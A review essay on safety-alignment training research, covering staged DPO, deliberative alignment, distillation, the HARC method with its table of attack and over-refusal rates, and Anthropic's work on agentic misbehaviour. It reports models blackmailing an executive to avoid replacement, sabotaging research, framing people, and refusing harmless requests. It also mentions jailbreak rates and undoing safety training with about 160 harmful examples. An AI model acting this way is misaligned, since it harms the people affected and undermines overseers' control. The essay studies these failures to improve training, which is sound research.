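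*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tries to deepen alignment in a different way. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely, but splits the training into stages. Averaged over three models, the suppression of unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the staged version. The paper describes this as much deeper alignment, but the total suppression over all positions also rose about threefold, so staging seems to have strengthened suppression everywhere rather than shifted it toward later tokens. The unsafe answers also came from the same distribution as the training data.

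### Reasoning over a written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) described a way to train reasoning models that targets their deliberation. OpenAI blamed earlier failures partly on models having to respond instantly and partly on their having to infer the rules from labeled examples, so the new method gave them the rules directly.

OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then showed a model requests together with the relevant parts of its safety policy, and collected chains of thought that discussed the policy before answering. People wrote the policy but none of the example answers. A second model, which could also read the policy, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the policy from the prompts and trained the reasoning model on the remaining text, so the model had to learn to recall the relevant rule as well as apply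 it. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the second model scored new responses with access to the policy and the reasoning model learned to reason in ways that earned higher scores.

OpenAI reported that the resulting model, o1, resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless ones. It also reported that o1 generalized strongly to safety scenarios unlike those in training. In one published example, a user encoded a request for help hiding from the police. o1 decoded the message, wrote that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with the policy and refused. Because the coded text contained no suspicious words, the reasoning helped o1 recognize the harm as well as respond to it.

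The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, though, because o1 also differed from the other models in general ability and in reasoning at length before every answer. Either difference could have helped.

A model trained this way may also learn to consult rules more than to weigh interests. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI also trained with deliberative alignment, reasoning made the model more likely to favor an approval procedure, even when the procedure harmed somebody. The training method may not be the cause, because OLMo-3 shifted in the same direction. Either way, success on OpenAI's benchmarks shows that a model applies the policy well, but not what it does when the policy is wrong or doesn't cover the situation.

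#### Copying the deliberation

Other developers often use a cheaper version, in which a small model (the student) learns from the reasoning of a larger one (the teacher). *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested this with seven teachers and six students of up to 14 billion parameters. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some of the unsafe behavior of the models they started from, and a safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student.

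The failures were inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request and found that, for many of the requests on which a student had failed, more than half of its answers were safe. At the last token of an unsafe answer, the student's activations were more similar to those of its original version than after a safe one. The training had apparently added a new way of responding without removing the old one, and which one the student used in a given run was partly chance.

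The researchers used this trace to choose the answer, out of eight, that least resembled the original model's processing. On three benchmarks, this lowered the success rate of attacks by an average of 28 to 35 percent, while choosing at random barely lowered it. The method still helped after reinforcement learning. The students' scores on math and general knowledge tests fell by 8 and 11 percent, which is more than the "minimal loss" the abstract mentions. An answer unlike the original model's could be more careful, but it could also simply be a refusal, and the main evaluation did not measure refusals of harmless requests.

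These results count against imitation as a way to instill reliable deliberation. They are weaker evidence about o1, since OpenAI used a far more capable model. They fit Yamaguchi and colleagues' suggestion that a distilled model can learn the form of deliberation without its full function.

### Training harm and refusal signals together

Chua and colleagues worked on the link directly. Since a model can represent harm without refusing, their method, HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), trains the two signals to appear together. It measures each signal as a cosine similarity, a for harm at the end of the request and b for refusal at the formatting token that follows. For a harmful request, the training minimizes

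L = max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where m is a target level. With invented values of m = 0.5, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, the harm signal is already strong enough and adds nothing, while the refusal signal adds 0.4, so the training pushes refusal up. For a harmless request, the corresponding loss pushes both signals down to zero or below. HARC applies the same rule to the average activations over the first 32 tokens of the response, so that a model that misses the danger in a request can still react to what it is writing. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original behavior on harmless ones.

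This formula gives the harm and refusal signals separate targets and links them only by setting both targets high on the same requests. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more closely aligned in the layers that Chua and colleagues had targeted and in later ones. This is consistent with a stronger link, but they don't report changing only the harm signal in the trained model to see whether refusal follows.

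The table's figures are percentages. The first column of figures shows the average success rate of four kinds of attack, and the other two show the refusal rates for harmless requests on two benchmarks.

| Model | Added training | Successful attacks | Mistaken refusals (XSTest) | Mistaken refusals (CoCoNot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
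| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC and DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | HARC and DPO | 26.0 | 5.7 | 9.4 |

HARC by itself mostly reduced mistaken refusals, and any increases were small. When Chua and colleagues combined it with DPO to get the lowest attack rate on Llama, mistaken refusals on CoCoNot rose from 7.4 to 19.5 percent, although they describe this version as preserving the original model's behavior on harmless requests. On Qwen, the combination was also less robust than HARC alone.

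Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data accounts for most of the fall in successful attacks. HARC's clearest advantage is that it made the models refuse more harmful requests without making them refuse more of everything. The coupling may not be the only reason, because HARC also includes the term that preserves behavior on harmless text, which the ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

HARC can only strengthen a model's existing recognition of harm. It helped least against requests hidden in computer code, where the attack rate on Llama fell only from 35 to 29 percent. The small models' activations on these requests resembled those on harmless ones, so the training had little recognition to strengthen. The effect was larger in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where the rate fell from 68.8 to 24.2 percent. Someone with access to a model's weights could undo HARC's effect by training the model on only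 about 160 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues suggest that this weakness comes from changing so little of the model.

### Teaching the reasons

All of these methods concern harmful requests, but an agent can also do harm without being asked, for example by blackmailing an executive to avoid being replaced. Anthropic found that safety training based on ordinary chats had not prepared its models for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would. They mostly used Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and a way to reach it unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime.

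Kutasov and colleagues first generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The misbehavior rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with an added instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty, and deleted the instruction before training. The model's choices in these responses were equally good, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on the best set of these responses lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set lowered it to about 1 percent.

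Even so, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. The model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did, so developers could not have judged its overall behavior from the blackmail test alone.

#### Advice that changed the adviser

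In the best training data, a user describes a dilemma in which they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The model takes no action in these conversations and faces no threat of its own. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations brought the misbehavior rate close to zero, as the 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had. The model trained on advice also did better in the audits.

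In the hospital scenario, OLMo-3 gave the right answer about what Dana should do but acted differently when placed in Dana's role. In this experiment, training on judgments about what other people should do changed the model's own actions. Developers may therefore be able to narrow the gap between judgment and action with data about judgment alone, at least in some models. Reblitz-Richardson adds that in OLMo-3, the gap was already present after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, and that later stages changed it little. The choice of example conversations, such as those in the advice data, may therefore affect the gap more than the reinforcement learning that follows.

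To produce the data, Claude drafted a response and then rewrote it using the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. Without the rewriting, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely less than the original, so the subject of the conversations was not enough by itself. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is likely, but the rewriting could have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, and the comparison does not separate the two.

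In the published examples, the original model wrote that using an executive's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail," then went ahead because its goal came first. The trained model listed five options, rejected blackmail as manipulative and unethical, and accepted that replacing it was a legitimate company decision. Since the original model had already recognized the problem, the training seems to have changed how much weight the model gave that problem relative to its goal. To confirm this, researchers would have to remove the moral reasoning from the trained model's responses and see whether the blackmail returned. If it did not, the training would have changed the model's inclination, and the reasoning would only be a justification for it.

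#### Changing the character

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on documents instead of conversations. They hypothesized that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly. In one test, Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They therefore trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which involved blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

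This training plausibly acts on the character the model presents, much as Zhong and Li blocked refusal by steering a model toward a compliant persona. But the character is not completely settled. The trained models, like Claude Opus 4.5, still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

### How far trained caution carries

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." According to the update, efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, because Kutasov and colleagues found one method that failed to carry over and do not claim that the others would work everywhere.

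The incidents with Mythos 5 are a harder test of their optimism. Anthropic had used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, presumably including Mythos 5. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It noted that earlier system cards had described both weaknesses, so Anthropic had known about them and its training had not removed them.

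The advice conversations may have prepared the model for a different kind of problem. In them, a user explains the situation and the assistant judges it, whereas Mythos 5 had to work out over many hours whether its targets were real, during a task that favored one answer. Training on a broader set of alignment environments reduced biased reasoning in a later variant, so more training can evidently help with this too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. The company paused access until it had built new evaluations and monitoring.

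The best evidence on the other side also comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small share of conversations that reward traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to otherwise standard reinforcement learning. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of training without these conversations on 44 of 53 evaluations that were not part of the training. If the conversations had no effect, it would do better on about half, but many of the evaluations measure related things, so they are not 53 independent tests.

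In a narrower experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained the model using only conversations about health, and it also improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. The trained model was harder to push toward bad behavior with hostile instructions but remained just as responsive to helpful ones. It also held up better than a comparison model when the researchers trained both on bad medical advice. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance may not come from the traits.

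Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with their own data. They got much weaker results on other open models, and suspect that their data was not good enough for those models or that newer models had less room to improve. The carryover has therefore appeared in at least two settings, but developers cannot rely on it. Neither study establishes whether the models recognize more harm, act more reliably on the harm they recognize, or have learned a style that graders like.

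Improvements from brief training can also carry over to new situations. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten measurable failures, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. The agents trained the target model for about 30 minutes at a time. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

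It is less clear whether such gains last when a model is later trained on other things. In its summary of that study, Anthropic says nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but their training environments were aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce those benefits. A harder test would be long training that rewards a model for finishing difficult tasks, because a model can sometimes finish sooner by ignoring a reason to stop. Jagadeesh and colleagues come closest to this test, since most of their training was standard, but they rewarded the good traits throughout.
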